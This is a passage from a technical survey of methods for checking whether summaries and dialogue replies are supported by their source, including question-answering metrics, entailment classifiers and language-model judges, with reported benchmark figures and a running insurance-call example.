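An extractive model cannot return a conclusion that nobody stated. When it finds no answer, the question scores 0, whether the claim is an invention like E or a sound inference like B. A question can also score 0 because the model missed an answer that is in the text. In one of Fabbri and colleagues' examples, an article and its summary both state that the rock group Twisted Sister will perform two shows. The model classified "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, so a correct statement scored 0. When the researchers forced it to answer, it returned "Twisted Sister", which would have scored 0.80.

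The percentages that Honovich and colleagues report work out to 468 questions with no answer in the source, from 600 selected replies. Of these questions, 87 (about 19%) came from replies that the annotators had labelled consistent. Those 87 may include small talk, missed answers and reasonable inferences, which the score does not distinguish.

### Questions that assume the claim

The question "Who recommended Plus?" presupposes that somebody did, and the only basis for that assumption is the claim being checked. The answering model may return a name as if the assumption were true, or it may treat the assumption as unsupported and return no answer.

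Cattan and colleagues ran Q² on a summary that said a man had died of measles. According to the source, he had measles, but doctors had not established why he died. One generated question asked what type of proceeding was held into the death of "a man who died of measles". The source's answer, an inquest, matched the summary's, so the question passed despite the unsupported cause of death. Another question, "Who died of measles?", failed, although the source does report that a man died.

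Kamoi and colleagues found that questions generated from a summary often copy its errors. On unfaithful summaries from one news collection, 93% of QAFactEval's questions contained an invented detail. This prevents the metric from showing which part of a summary is wrong, and a simple search for words missing from the source located errors better. The copied errors do little harm if the aim is only to judge the summary as a whole, because it is unfaithful anyway.

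Inferential claims can score low even when nothing in them is invented. The question "Who switched so that the daughter could keep seeing Dr. Lee?" assumes the motive in claim B. A strict model may find no such motive in the call and return no answer, so the fact that the customer switched also scores 0.

Better question writers do not necessarily solve this. Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 short, medium and long questions for 150 summaries, and these questions located errors no better than automatic ones. Long questions copied more invented details, while short ones were often ambiguous. For example, one summary gave only Cambridgeshire as an answer to "Where was there heavy rain?", but the article also mentioned rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. Choosing the best question for each phrase with hindsight helped, but that requires knowing the errors in advance. They conclude that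 the problem "cannot be fixed solely by stronger" models. They studied only news summaries, and they warn that summaries of dialogue may contain quite different errors.

### What newer models change

Much of this evidence comes from small models released between 2018 and 2021, and the models' own limitations caused some of the failures. Wang and colleagues examined 400 of QAGS's questions by hand and found that the model had answered 32.5% of them incorrectly from the article. A current language model would get many of those right. It could also write a "why" question for claim B and answer in its own words, so it would not need to build the question around a noun phrase or find a sentence to copy.

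When only part of the procedure is updated, the check still works much better on restated content than on added content. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) checks plain-language summaries of medical research. A language model, Llama 3.1, picks the expected answers, but an older extractive model still answers the questions. The paper reports AUC, the chance that an accurate summary scores higher than one with errors added, so 50% is guessing. With only the research abstract as context, the AUC was 94.8% for sentences that restate the abstract and 72.7% for sentences that add definitions or background.

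Added background and inferences both need knowledge that the source does not contain, though they are not the same thing. When You and Guo included medical textbooks and a clinical reference work in the context, the AUC for added background rose to 81.0%. A textbook can explain what a bronchodilator is, but an insurer has no equivalent source on why a particular customer switched. Using GPT-4o instead of Llama 3.1 to pick the expected answers made no statistically significant difference.

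In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025) used the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo both to write and to answer the questions. They used only yes/no questions, which can contain a whole claim without assuming that it is true. For example, "Did Dr. Lee recommend Plus?" can be answered "no", whereas "Who recommended Plus?" assumes that someone did. A yes/no question can also directly test the motive in claim B.

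Their scoring still doesn't distinguish sound inferences from inventions. If the answer to a question is "yes" or "no" based on the summary but "unknown" based on the source, the metric counts a hallucination. A cautious model could answer "unknown" to questions about the motives in both B and E, since the customer states neither.

The extra steps also introduced errors. One of the summarisers that Gilhuly and Shahzad tested, TextRank, copies two sentences from the article, so almost everything in its summaries should pass. The question-based check rated these summaries only 80% consistent, compared with 88% when the same model listed the facts in each summary and checked them directly. GPT-3.5-Turbo also failed to reproduce its own answer key for about 13% to 17% of the questions, partly because of formatting failures. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

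Models that answer in their own words can also invent an answer. *FECT*, the study of contact-centre calls, gives an example in which the transcript contained only a voicemail message. When asked "What did the customer call about?", a language model replied that the customer had called about "the management system". If a model were asked why the customer in the insurance call switched, it might guess that the reason was to keep Dr. Lee. That guess would match claim B, but perhaps only because the model and the summary's writer make the same assumptions about customers.

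Developers can tell a model when to treat an inference as an answer. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a claim checker to ask useful questions, and a judging model decides whether the document can answer each one. The prompt tells the judge to accept answers that can be "directly inferred from stated facts", but not those that require outside knowledge. If unsure, the judge must choose "not answerable". George Harrison's age would count as answerable because it takes only a subtraction, but the motive in claim B probably would not, because it needs a warrant. The reward multiplies the judge's verdict, 0 or 1, by other scores, so training discourages questions about such motives.

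Scoring by degree could separate the two motives. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a language model write general questions to be scored from 0 to 10, such as how well the evidence justifies a claim. It also prompts the model for questions about overgeneralisation, an error that questions about noun phrases can miss. Claim B might score 7 and claim E 1, but the developer would still have to decide which scores count as supported.

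As a question includes more of the claim, answering it becomes almost the same task as deciding whether the context entails the claim. Kamoi and colleagues make this point about long questions and recommend entailment models instead. Fabbri and colleagues got their best result by combining question answering with entailment and training the combination on human labels, which raised balanced accuracy on their test data from 77.8% to 79.5%.

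## Entailment models

An *entailment model* is a classifier that compares a claim with a text without writing any questions. Its input is a *premise*, here the context or part of it, and a *hypothesis*, here the claim. It outputs one of three labels: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral about it. Researchers call this task natural language inference (NLI). Most entailment models learned it from large collections of labelled sentence pairs.

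### From three labels to a score

Under the standard definitions, which Havaldar and colleagues restate, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is definitely correct given the premise, contradicts it if it is definitely incorrect, and is neutral about it otherwise. The insurance call entails claim A, that Plus covers Dr. Lee from March. It contradicts "Plus does not cover Dr. Lee" and is neutral about "Dr. Lee is over fifty".

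The model gives each label a probability. Call these e for entailment, c for contradiction and n for neutral, so that e + c + n = 1. The simplest faithfulness score is e, and the claim passes if e is above a threshold such as 0.5. Some checkers use e − c instead. These invented numbers show how the two scores behave when the premise is the whole call:

| Claim | e | c | n | e − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
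| A: Plus covers Dr. Lee from March | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| B: Switched to keep Dr. Lee | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| E: Switched because Dr. Lee recommended Plus | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Plus does not cover Dr. Lee | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 | −0.95 |

Subtracting c moves the contradicted claim far from the others. Claims B and E both stay near zero, although B is a reasonable inference and E is an invention.

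The value e is the model's confidence that "entailed" is the right label, not the probability that the claim is true. If the call makes it 75% likely that the customer was frustrated, claim C is not certain, so its correct label is neutral and a perfect classifier would give it an e of 0 rather than 0.75. Real models are less strict, but a developer can't assume that lowering the threshold on e will accept likely inferences before unlikely ones.

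### Scoring each passage separately

Early attempts to use entailment models on summaries mostly failed. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) cite a study in which such a model was right about a summary's consistency 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They attribute this to the models having learned from pairs of sentences but being given whole documents. In one of their examples, a model gave an entailment probability of 0.91 to a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support in the document.

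SummaC splits the document into M passages and the summary into N claims, usually one sentence each. The entailment model scores every passage against every claim, which gives a matrix of M × N scores. For the same example, the matrix is:

| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Passage 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Passage 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Passage 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
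| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Each claim keeps only its highest score, which comes from the passage that supports it best. If E_ij is the score of passage i for claim j, the summary's score is the average of these maximums:

score = (1/N) Σ_j max_i E_ij = (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04)/3 = 0.67.

Without the unsupported third sentence, the summary would score 0.985.

A single wrong score can determine the maximum, so Laban and colleagues also trained a version that uses every score in the column. It counts how many of a claim's scores fall into each of 50 narrow ranges and learns a weight for each range. On six collections of news summaries, its balanced accuracy averaged 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the plain maximum and 69.4% for QuestEval, the best question-based metric in the comparison.

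The benefit of splitting texts into sentences depended on the model. With a model trained on the standard MNLI dataset, the maximum method scored 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on single sentences. With a stronger model, also trained on pairs built to teach small factual differences, the method scored 72.1% either way. The stronger model's score rose slightly, to 73.1%, when it compared each summary sentence with the whole document. So splitting the document seems to have compensated for a weakness that better training can remove, at least for news articles of ordinary length.

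Laban and colleagues also tested which label probabilities to use. With their strongest model, the entailment probability alone gave 74.4%. Adding the contradiction probability lowered this to 74.0%, but it raised two other models' scores by 0.4 and 1.0 points.

### Support spread over several turns

Taking the maximum assumes that one passage is enough to support a claim. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail when a summary sentence fuses several sentences from the document. In conversation it can fail on a plain restatement. Here are invented entailment scores for three claims about the insurance call, with one turn per passage:

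| Premise | Claim A | Claim B | Claim E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer: "My daughter sees Dr. Lee. Does the Plus plan cover him?" | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Agent: "Yes, from March." | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Customer: "Then switch me over. This is the third time I've called about it." | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Highest single turn | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Whole call | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Claim A fails when checked against one turn at a time, because the agent's answer means little without the question. Joining the two turns solves this. Claim B also draws on several turns, with the daughter and the doctor in one, the cover in another and the request to switch in a third. But joining all the turns barely helps claim B, because even the whole call makes the motive only likely. A longer premise can therefore entail restatements and strict deductions, but defeasible inferences remain neutral.

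The maximum also doesn't account for defeaters, because no later turn can lower it. Checking the highest contradiction score as well should catch a rebutting remark such as "She's changing doctors anyway. I just want the lower premium." It would still miss an undercutting remark such as "My employer makes me ask about every doctor we use", which on its own neither entails nor contradicts claim B.

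Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, measured what splitting does to a trained checker. They ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger relative of the MiniCheck models, on whole documents and then on pieces of about 500 words, accepting a claim if any one piece supported it. These are the results for summaries of broadcast interviews and council meetings, in percent:

| | Interviews, whole | Interviews, split | Meetings, whole | Meetings, split |
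|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted | 91.6 | 83.8 | 90.6 | 82.0 |
| Unsupported claims rejected | 52.5 | 60.2 | 63.7 | 69.6 |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.1 | 72.0 | 77.1 | 75.8 |

Splitting the transcript made the checker reject more claims, both supported and unsupported, and most of that change doesn't show up in the balanced accuracy. Splitting can also greatly increase a summariser's reported error rate. People marked 14.0% of one summariser's claims about the meetings as unsupported. The checker flagged 17.2% when it had the whole transcript and 29.1% when it had pieces.

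To test whether scattered evidence was the cause, Godbole and Jia counted how many of a claim's word pairs appeared in the whole document and how many in the best single piece. If the best piece contained fewer, the claim probably drew on distant passages. On 8 of the 11 datasets they examined, more than 10% of the claims with fewer pairs in the best piece went from supported to unsupported after splitting, while fewer than 5% changed in the other direction. Claims that lost no word pairs changed less often on most datasets.

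### One matched turn

Current systems still check claims against single passages. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Summarization*, describe ProMem, which extracts facts about users from past conversations so that a chatbot can use them later. It checks each extracted entry in four steps:

1. Find the one dialogue turn that is most relevant to the entry.
2. Run an entailment model on that turn and the entry, and keep the entry if the label is "entailed".
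3. Otherwise, split the entry into smaller facts and compare each with the same turn.
4. Send any fact that is neutral or contradicted to a language model, along with the turn, to revise or discard.

Suppose ProMem extracts "The daughter's doctor is Dr. Lee, whom Plus covers from March" and matches it to the customer's opening question. That turn entails the fact about the doctor but is neutral about the coverage, which the customer was asking about. The language model then receives the coverage fact with a question that doesn't support it, and could reasonably discard the fact even though the next turn confirms it.

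ProMem's results give little sign that this happens often. Without the verification steps, the accuracy of the stored entries fell from 94.7% to 93.4%, so the steps removed some errors. If they had also removed many correct facts, the system should have captured more of the reference facts without verification. It captured slightly fewer, 80.8% compared with 81.4%. Yang and colleagues also check some links between events, such as causes, separately and against the whole dialogue, so a motive like the one in claim B could get a broader check than a simple fact about cover.

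Rewriting a claim before the comparison can supply some missing context. *BiCon-Gate* (2026) tested this on dialogue claims, giving an entailment model the correct evidence each time. The macro-F1 was 61.1% without rewriting, and tidying colloquial wording changed it by at most 0.2 points. Replacing pronouns and similar expressions with what they referred to produced a noticeable gain, and worked most reliably when a filter screened the rewrites. Having a model rewrite the claim in a single step lowered the score to 56.9%. Replacing pronouns wouldn't be enough for "Yes, from March", which has no pronouns and leaves out the statement it confirms.

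### What "neutral" contains

The "neutral" label covers every claim that is neither certain nor ruled out, so it includes both sound inferences and fabrications. Two of Havaldar and colleagues' examples show this. In one, Teresa asks her colleague Alicia on a Friday whether she wants to hang out later, and Alicia says, "I could do with a stiff drink." The dataset labels "Alicia would benefit from a night out" as neutral, although many readers would accept it. In the other, the story never mentions a cashier's age, and the dataset also labels the claim that the cashier is middle-aged as neutral.

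Contradiction classifications are much easier to interpret than neutral ones. In *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) ran an entailment model on nine collections of summaries, chatbot replies and paraphrases. About 2,700 texts that people had labelled faithful got an entailment score near 0, and the model classified almost all of them as neutral. But nearly every text it classified as contradictory was unfaithful.

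This explains why e − c can work better than e alone. Subtracting c raised the AUC by 9.1 points on the DialFact replies and by 6.5 points on the replies that Honovich and colleagues labelled to test Q², but the average gain over all nine collections was only 1.9 points. The subtraction helps by moving contradictions to the bottom of the ranking, but it can't rank neutral texts against each other unless their small e and c values differ.

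A developer who uses the labels must therefore decide how to handle neutral claims. Rejecting them all would reject claim B along with claim E, but accepting them all would also accept the invented 50 mg of amitriptyline in the clinical note, because the transcript doesn't contradict it. As a compromise, ProMem passes neutral facts to a language model, but it does the same with contradicted facts and so doesn't use the distinction between neutral and contradicted.

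### Phrases that need no support

Some of the faithful replies that score as neutral contain small talk instead of inferences. In an example from Steen and colleagues, the source states that American pancakes are similar to Scotch pancakes, and the chatbot replies, "yes , i love american pancakes , they are like scotch pancakes". Annotators labelled the reply faithful because they ignored the remark about loving pancakes. An entailment model compares the whole reply with the source, which does not mention what the speaker loves.

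Steen and colleagues wrote ten phrases that should not affect a verdict. They added a random one to each example in an existing training set, left the label unchanged, and trained the model further on the result. This raised AUC by 3.3 points on DialFact and 4.2 points on the Q² replies, less than subtracting c did. Combining both changes with averaging the model's output over 15 slightly randomised runs raised AUC from 81.8% to 92.5% on DialFact and from 79.8% to 89.4% on the Q² replies.

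On the third dialogue collection, an early version of BEGIN, the AUC fell slightly from 80.4% to 79.3%. Steen and colleagues attribute the drop to one of the collection's two chatbots, which said "I" more often and was also unfaithful more often. This gave an advantage to a model that scored responses containing "I" as less faithful.

Another test checked directly whether first-person statements lower the score. On the Q² replies, the word "I" had almost no correlation with the human labels (−0.03) but a correlation of −0.32 with the original model's scores. The changes weakened this correlation to −0.19, so the improved model still penalised replies for containing "I".

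Whether a phrase needs support depends on who is speaking. A chatbot that says "I love pancakes" is being friendly, but in a summary, "The customer loves pancakes" is a claim about a real person. A phrase can also be both friendly and a claim, as when the insurer's chatbot says "I can hear how frustrated you are", which expresses sympathy and makes the evaluation in claim C. A model trained to ignore friendly phrases might ignore that evaluation too.

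### Bias towards copied wording

Godbole and Jia found that wording affects verdicts even when evidence is not scattered. They tested five checkers: three trained classifiers from the MiniCheck family and two prompted older GPT models. For each claim, they computed the share of its pairs of adjacent words that also occur in the document. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most pairs with the document. They were also more likely to reject supported claims that shared few pairs.

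By the same measure, claims about the insurance call score as follows:

| Claim | Word pairs found in the call | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A: Plus covers Dr. Lee from March | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |
| B: The customer switched so that the daughter could keep seeing Dr. Lee | 1 of 11 | 0.09 |
| C: The customer was frustrated | 0 of 3 | 0.00 |
| E: The customer switched because Dr. Lee recommended Plus | 1 of 7 | 0.14 |

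The invented claim E overlaps with the call slightly more than the reasonable claims B and C do. A checker biased toward overlap would judge inferences more strictly, even if its developer wanted it to accept them.

The study does not separate inferences from paraphrases, since both have low overlap, so it can't show which is harder to check. People may also have found reworded claims harder to label, and Godbole and Jia acknowledge that mistakes or ambiguity in the human labels could affect their analysis.

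### A dataset of implied entailments

Havaldar and colleagues tried to make entailment models accept more inferences by training them on a new dataset, INLI. It divides entailments into explicit ones and implied ones, which need an extra mental step, so each claim has one of four labels. INLI has 10,000 premises with four hypotheses each, one per label, which makes 40,000 pairs. The premises come from four older datasets:

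| Source | Contents | Pairs in INLI |
|---|---|---|
| LUDWIG | Questions with indirect answers | 1,956 |
| Circa | Questions with indirect answers | 18,044 |
| NormBank | Behaviour and whether it is acceptable in a given setting | 10,000 |
| Social Chemistry | Social situations with a rule of thumb | 10,000 |

For the two question-and-answer sources, a template turned each exchange into a short premise with named speakers. The language model Gemini-Pro then wrote a claim that followed from the indirect answer. For the other two sources, it wrote both the premise and the implied claim. It then altered words in the implied claim to make an explicit, a neutral and a contradictory version, and paraphrased most of the claims. In earlier attempts, the wording had revealed the labels, because neutral claims were shorter and contradictions nearly always contained a negation.

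The paper's six authors checked the labels by annotating 200 pairs, with three people judging each. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.71. At least two of the three chose the dataset's label for 93.5% of all pairs and 94% of implied entailments. The annotators had written the definitions and practised together on 16 examples, so outsiders would probably agree less.

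A model trained only on INLI's hypotheses, without the premises, still got 59.5% of the labels right, compared with 25% for random guessing among four labels. Havaldar and colleagues say this is in line with other datasets, where the figures range from 51.6% to 70.9% with three labels. But some of the accuracy of models trained on INLI may come from patterns in Gemini-Pro's writing.

### Results on implied entailments

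Havaldar and colleagues trained copies of one model, T5-XXL, on each of four standard entailment datasets and tested them on INLI. The table also gives the share of each dataset's own entailments that their classifier labelled as implied:

| Training data | Implied share of its entailments | Implied entailments recognised | Explicit entailments recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford NLI | 9.3% | 50.0% | 94.3% |
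| Multi-Genre NLI | 3.7% | 52.8% | 96.5% |
| Adversarial NLI | 15.7% | 71.4% | 98.3% |
| Worker-and-AI NLI | 5.5% | 52.5% | 90.5% |

Every model recognised far fewer implied entailments than explicit ones. Havaldar and colleagues suggest that the models saw too few implied examples in training, because training on Adversarial NLI, which has the largest share of them, gave the best result. The other three datasets don't follow this pattern, since Stanford NLI has the second-highest share and gave the lowest accuracy. Adversarial NLI is also harder in general, which may explain some of the gain.

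The paper compares scores around 50% to random guessing, but every item in that column is an entailment. A model that consistently accepted only conclusions that are certain could also miss half of them. Some of the "errors" may therefore come from applying the "definitely correct" definition more strictly than INLI's labels do.

Havaldar and colleagues took a T5-XXL model trained on all four standard datasets and briefly trained it further on INLI, with INLI's two entailment labels merged into one. Its accuracy on INLI rose from 77.8% to 90.9%. On the standard datasets, the largest change was a drop from 93.4% to 92.1% on Stanford NLI, and accuracy on Adversarial NLI rose from 72.5% to 73.4%.

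*Automated Fact-Checking in Dialogue* (2023) reports that training fact-checking models on dialogue improved their results on DialFact but lowered their accuracy on FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, by up to 15%. Havaldar and colleagues stopped training early to avoid this kind of decline.

With all four labels, a T5-XXL model trained on INLI reached 92.4% overall and 88.5% on implied entailments. The paper also gives scores for six language models that its authors prompted with eight examples in August 2024:

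| Model | All labels | Implied entailments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 77.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 60.8% |
| Mistral-Large | 74.4% | 73.5% |
| Gemini-Flash | 73.7% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.6% | 73.8% |

The paper reports that all models did worse on implied entailments, but Claude 3 Sonnet did better on them than it did overall. These models are several generations old, so their 2024 scores are not a guide to current ability. The scores also understate how often the models accepted an inference, because labelling an implied entailment as explicit counted as an error. A faithfulness check would pass the claim under either label.

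Models trained on one kind of situation lost accuracy on another. A model trained only on INLI's conversations scored 96.5% on conversations but 69.5% on the social situations. One trained only on the social situations scored 91.3% on those but 79.6% on conversations. INLI's conversations are mostly single questions with single answers, and models trained on them may do poorly on specialised text such as medical or legal writing, according to the INLI paper. An hour-long call about insurance differs greatly from both kinds of training example.

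A fourth label, implied entailment, could in principle separate claim B from claim E, which would be neutral. Claim E is probably the easier of the two to label, because it mentions a recommendation that never happened, and many of INLI's neutral claims contain a similar invented detail. "The customer switched to save money" would be harder because it invents no event and people often switch for that reason, though nothing in the call supports it.

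INLI's labels are not a clear guide to such motives. In the premise of one example labelled neutral, Daniel is eager to get to his next class and rushes past a classmate after a lecture. The hypothesis is that he disapproves of socialising during class, but his eagerness gives him another reason to hurry. Yet Jeanette's belief about bad neighbours is labelled as implied, although her complaint could also have another reason.

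## Language models as judges

A *language-model judge* is a general language model used to check whether a context supports a claim. Developers write its instructions, or *prompt*, in ordinary language. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton (2024) gave ChatGPT a typical prompt, which defines a summary as consistent if the dialogue supports all the information in it and requires a "yes" or "no" answer.

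### What a judge can add

A judge can process the whole insurance call at once, so it can combine "Yes, from March" with the question before it and mark claim A, that Plus covers Dr. Lee from March, as supported. If a longer call included the line "My employer makes me ask about every doctor we use", the judge could also detect that this weakens claim B, that the customer switched so the daughter could keep seeing Dr. Lee.

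Unlike question-based metrics and entailment models, a judge can also write out a warrant. For claim B, the warrant might be that people who ask about a doctor and then switch usually want to keep that doctor. This comes from the judge's general knowledge, not the call, but once it is written down, someone who knows the insurer's customers can dispute it.

### When the writer and the judge share an assumption

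A model that judges a claim may rely on the same assumption as the model that wrote it. In an example from Ramprasad and colleagues, Greg has to work late and asks Betsy to pick up Johnny. She can't, and reminds him that Tuesdays are his days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which neither speaker says. He could be a nephew staying with them. A model that assumes two people who take turns at the kindergarten are the child's parents could write "their son" and later approve it for the same reason.

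Suppose that 100 claims rest on generally plausible assumptions that the conversations do not support. If a judge approves every claim whose assumption it shares with the writer, it will approve 30 of these claims when it shares 30 of the assumptions and 80 when it shares 80.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each share the assumption in 30% of cases, independently, a majority approves about 22 of the 100 claims (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216). If all three share it in the same cases, the majority still approves 30.

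To test for shared assumptions, researchers could have two models write summaries, have each model judge both sets, and have people label the claims. Shared assumptions would be a likely explanation if each model missed more unsupported inferences in its own summaries than the other model did. The experiment by Ramprasad and colleagues can't show this because it used only OpenAI models as judges and combined the results for two summarisers.

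### Circumstantial inference

GPT-4 and the much smaller Alpaca-13B summarised dialogues from SAMSum, a collection of short chats that linguists made up, and DialogSum, a collection of everyday spoken conversations. Two professional fact-checkers marked every part of a summary that misrepresented the dialogue or lacked evidence in it.

About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one such error, as did over 30% of the two models' summaries combined. Ramprasad and colleagues contrast this with an error rate below 5% for GPT-3's summaries of news articles, although that rate comes from another study with its own annotators.

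One of the paper's authors, a linguist, then sorted the errors into types. These examples illustrate five of them:

| Type of error | Dialogue | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstantial inference | Peyton wants a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." | Peyton is Cameron's daughter. |
| Logical error | Jane suggests 4:30 instead of 5. | Jane suggests meeting later. |
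| World knowledge | A speaker plans to vote for "Biden". | The speaker plans to vote for Joe Biden. |
| Referential error | Person 2 says, "Please call me or send e-mail." | Person 1 invites Person 2 to call or email. |
| Figurative misinterpretation | Alyssa jokes that a singer acts as if she "nailed" the national anthem. | Alyssa likes the singer's version. |

Ramprasad and colleagues explain circumstantial inference with Grice's maxim of quantity. Cameron and Peyton both know how they are related, so neither needs to mention it, and the model infers the relationship from the word "Honey". But people also call their partners "honey", and adults play video games. The evidence that Peyton is a daughter is arguably weaker than the evidence for claim B, so the category covers inferences of very different strength. The researchers accept that such inferences may be reasonable in everyday chat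 but consider them more serious in medicine, for example if a model summarizing a conversation infers from a mention of blood sugar that the patient has diabetes.

Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors in the language models' summaries, compared with 1% for BART, an older model trained specifically to write summaries. Logical errors made up about 17% of the language models' errors and over 50% of the older models' errors. Attributing a statement or action to the wrong person accounted for 58% of the language models' referential errors but 5% of BART's.

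The 38% and 1% are not strictly comparable, because the marked errors in BART's summaries came from earlier datasets with different annotators. If those annotators accepted plausible family relationships, BART's circumstantial inferences would be missing from the count. Only one person sorted the errors, so we don't know whether others would have sorted them the same way. The gap is probably too large for these problems to explain all of it.

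If circumstantial inferences counted as faithful, more than a third of the language models' errors would disappear, but almost none of BART's would. The decision to count them therefore affects how much better the newer models appear.

### How well ChatGPT found the errors

Ramprasad and colleagues then tested whether automatic checkers could find these errors. They used four older metrics and three ways of prompting ChatGPT:

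- The direct prompt asks whether the whole summary is consistent.
- The general span prompt asks for a list of unsupported words or phrases, called *spans*. A second prompt rates the support for each span from 1 to 5, and any rating below 5 counts as an error.
- The error-specific method uses a separate prompt for each type of error, followed by the same rating step.

A "few-shot" prompt includes four worked examples, and a "zero-shot" prompt has none. The table gives the balanced accuracy of verdicts on whole summaries, in percent:

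| Checker | Older models' summaries | Language models' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| QAFactEval | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| SummaC, highest score | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| SummaC, trained version | 51.2 | 46.9 |
| ChatGPT, direct, zero-shot | 73.0 | 60.3 |
| ChatGPT, direct, few-shot | 72.1 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT, general spans, zero-shot | 73.5 | 63.9 |
| ChatGPT, general spans, few-shot | 72.2 | 64.8 |
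| ChatGPT, error-specific, zero-shot | 73.8 | 68.0 |
| ChatGPT, error-specific, few-shot | 75.6 | 70.3 |

The four older metrics, which rely on question answering or entailment, scored near or below the chance level of 50% on both groups of summaries. They did just as badly on the older models' summaries, where circumstantial inferences are probably rare, so inference can't be the main reason for their low scores.

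The metrics' low accuracy may also come from reversed verdicts. According to the description of the method, a score above the threshold counts as nonfactual, but in all four metrics a higher score means better support. If the researchers applied the threshold that way, correcting the verdicts would change a balanced accuracy of x% to (100 − x)%. QAFactEval's 39.8% on the language models' summaries would become 60.2%, almost the same as the direct zero-shot prompt's 60.3%. The description may only contain a writing error, and the low accuracy could have other causes, such as setting the thresholds on only about 150 examples. Even so, the table is weak evidence that these metrics fail on inferences in particular.

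With the direct zero-shot prompt, ChatGPT's balanced accuracy was 12.7 points lower on the language models' summaries than on the older models'. ChatGPT may have accepted plausible inferences that the fact-checkers had rejected, perhaps because it tends to make the same inferences as the models that wrote the summaries. But the newer summaries also tended to be longer and less literal, and different people labelled the two sets, so these differences could also explain the gap.

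Scores for each type of error would help separate these explanations, but the paper gives them only in bar charts. According to its text, the error-specific prompts notably improved the detection of circumstantial inferences. The conference poster by Ramprasad and colleagues states that all the metrics performed poorly on such inferences. Both statements could be true if detection improved from a very low level.

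The error-specific prompt for circumstantial inferences defines the category and asks ChatGPT to list every example. Its success suggests that a judge can find such inferences when told to look for them, but it doesn't show that the judge can tell good ones from bad ones. Given the same prompt for the insurance call, ChatGPT would probably list both claim B and claim C, that the customer was frustrated. The rating step might then reject both, because a span passes only if it is rated 5, for full support. A reasonable inference rated 4 would count as an error, even though the researchers wanted to avoid flagging details that rest only on common sense.

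The researchers also compared the spans that each method flagged with those the annotators had marked. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

| Method | Older models' summaries | Language models' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 10.2 | 8.5 |
| General spans, zero-shot | 23.6 | 30.6 |
| General spans, few-shot | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Error-specific, zero-shot | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| Error-specific, few-shot | 29.0 | 33.2 |

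Even the best method had a precision of 35.6% and a recall of 31.1% on the language models' summaries. The two fact-checkers' agreement with each other, measured by F1, was 66.9%. ChatGPT may therefore have correctly rejected some summaries but misidentified the unsupported part.

### Finding evidence before deciding

Later work gives judges more guidance on how to reach a verdict. *CLATTER* uses a single prompt with three stages. The judge splits the claim into parts, looks for a passage that supports or contradicts each part, and labels each part as entailed, contradicted or neutral. It then accepts the claim only if every part is entailed.

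On summaries of broadcast interviews from Tang and colleagues' dataset, the guidance raised the accuracy of all four models trained to reason at length before answering. The gains ranged from 1.4 points (o4-mini, from 80.2% to 81.6%) to 9.6 points (QwQ-32B-Preview, from 70.2% to 79.8%). Accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 7.2 points for the four models without such training.

Two of the paper's authors checked the written reasoning of QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 by hand. The models handled the evidence correctly, by finding a relevant passage or recognising that there was none, for about 70% of the parts without guidance and 97% or 98% with it. The sample was small, with 20 claims from each of two datasets.

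Splitting the claims seems to have contributed little. In a test on 100 interview claims, eight models averaged 68.8% accuracy without guidance and 68.3% when the prompt asked only for splitting. Average accuracy rose to 72.3% when the models also had to distinguish neutral from contradicted parts, and was 71.6% when they had to cite evidence as well. Si and colleagues also found little benefit from splitting. When GPT-4.1 split the claims beforehand, the average scores of ten checkers changed by at most 0.5 points.

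Citing a passage is enough for claim A, because the two-line exchange settles it. For claim B, a judge can cite the question about Dr. Lee and the request to switch, but none of the three stages includes stating or assessing the warrant that connects this evidence to the motive. A judge that applies the labels strictly will call the motive neutral and reject claim B, while a more lenient judge may accept it without writing down why.

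### Separate checks for inferences

Another approach is to identify inferences first and check them differently. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey, describe a system of this kind called HalluTree, which comes from Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues (2025), in *HalluTree*. GPT-4o first splits a summary into claims and sorts them into three groups:

| Group | Definition | Check |
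|---|---|---|
| Extractive | A passage directly supports or refutes the claim | Two small classifiers, which must both reject the claim for it to fail |
| Inferential | The claim is about the subject of the source, but no passage settles it directly | A language model lists supporting facts and reasons from them |
| Unverifiable | An opinion, a judgement or general knowledge | None, because the system drops the claim |

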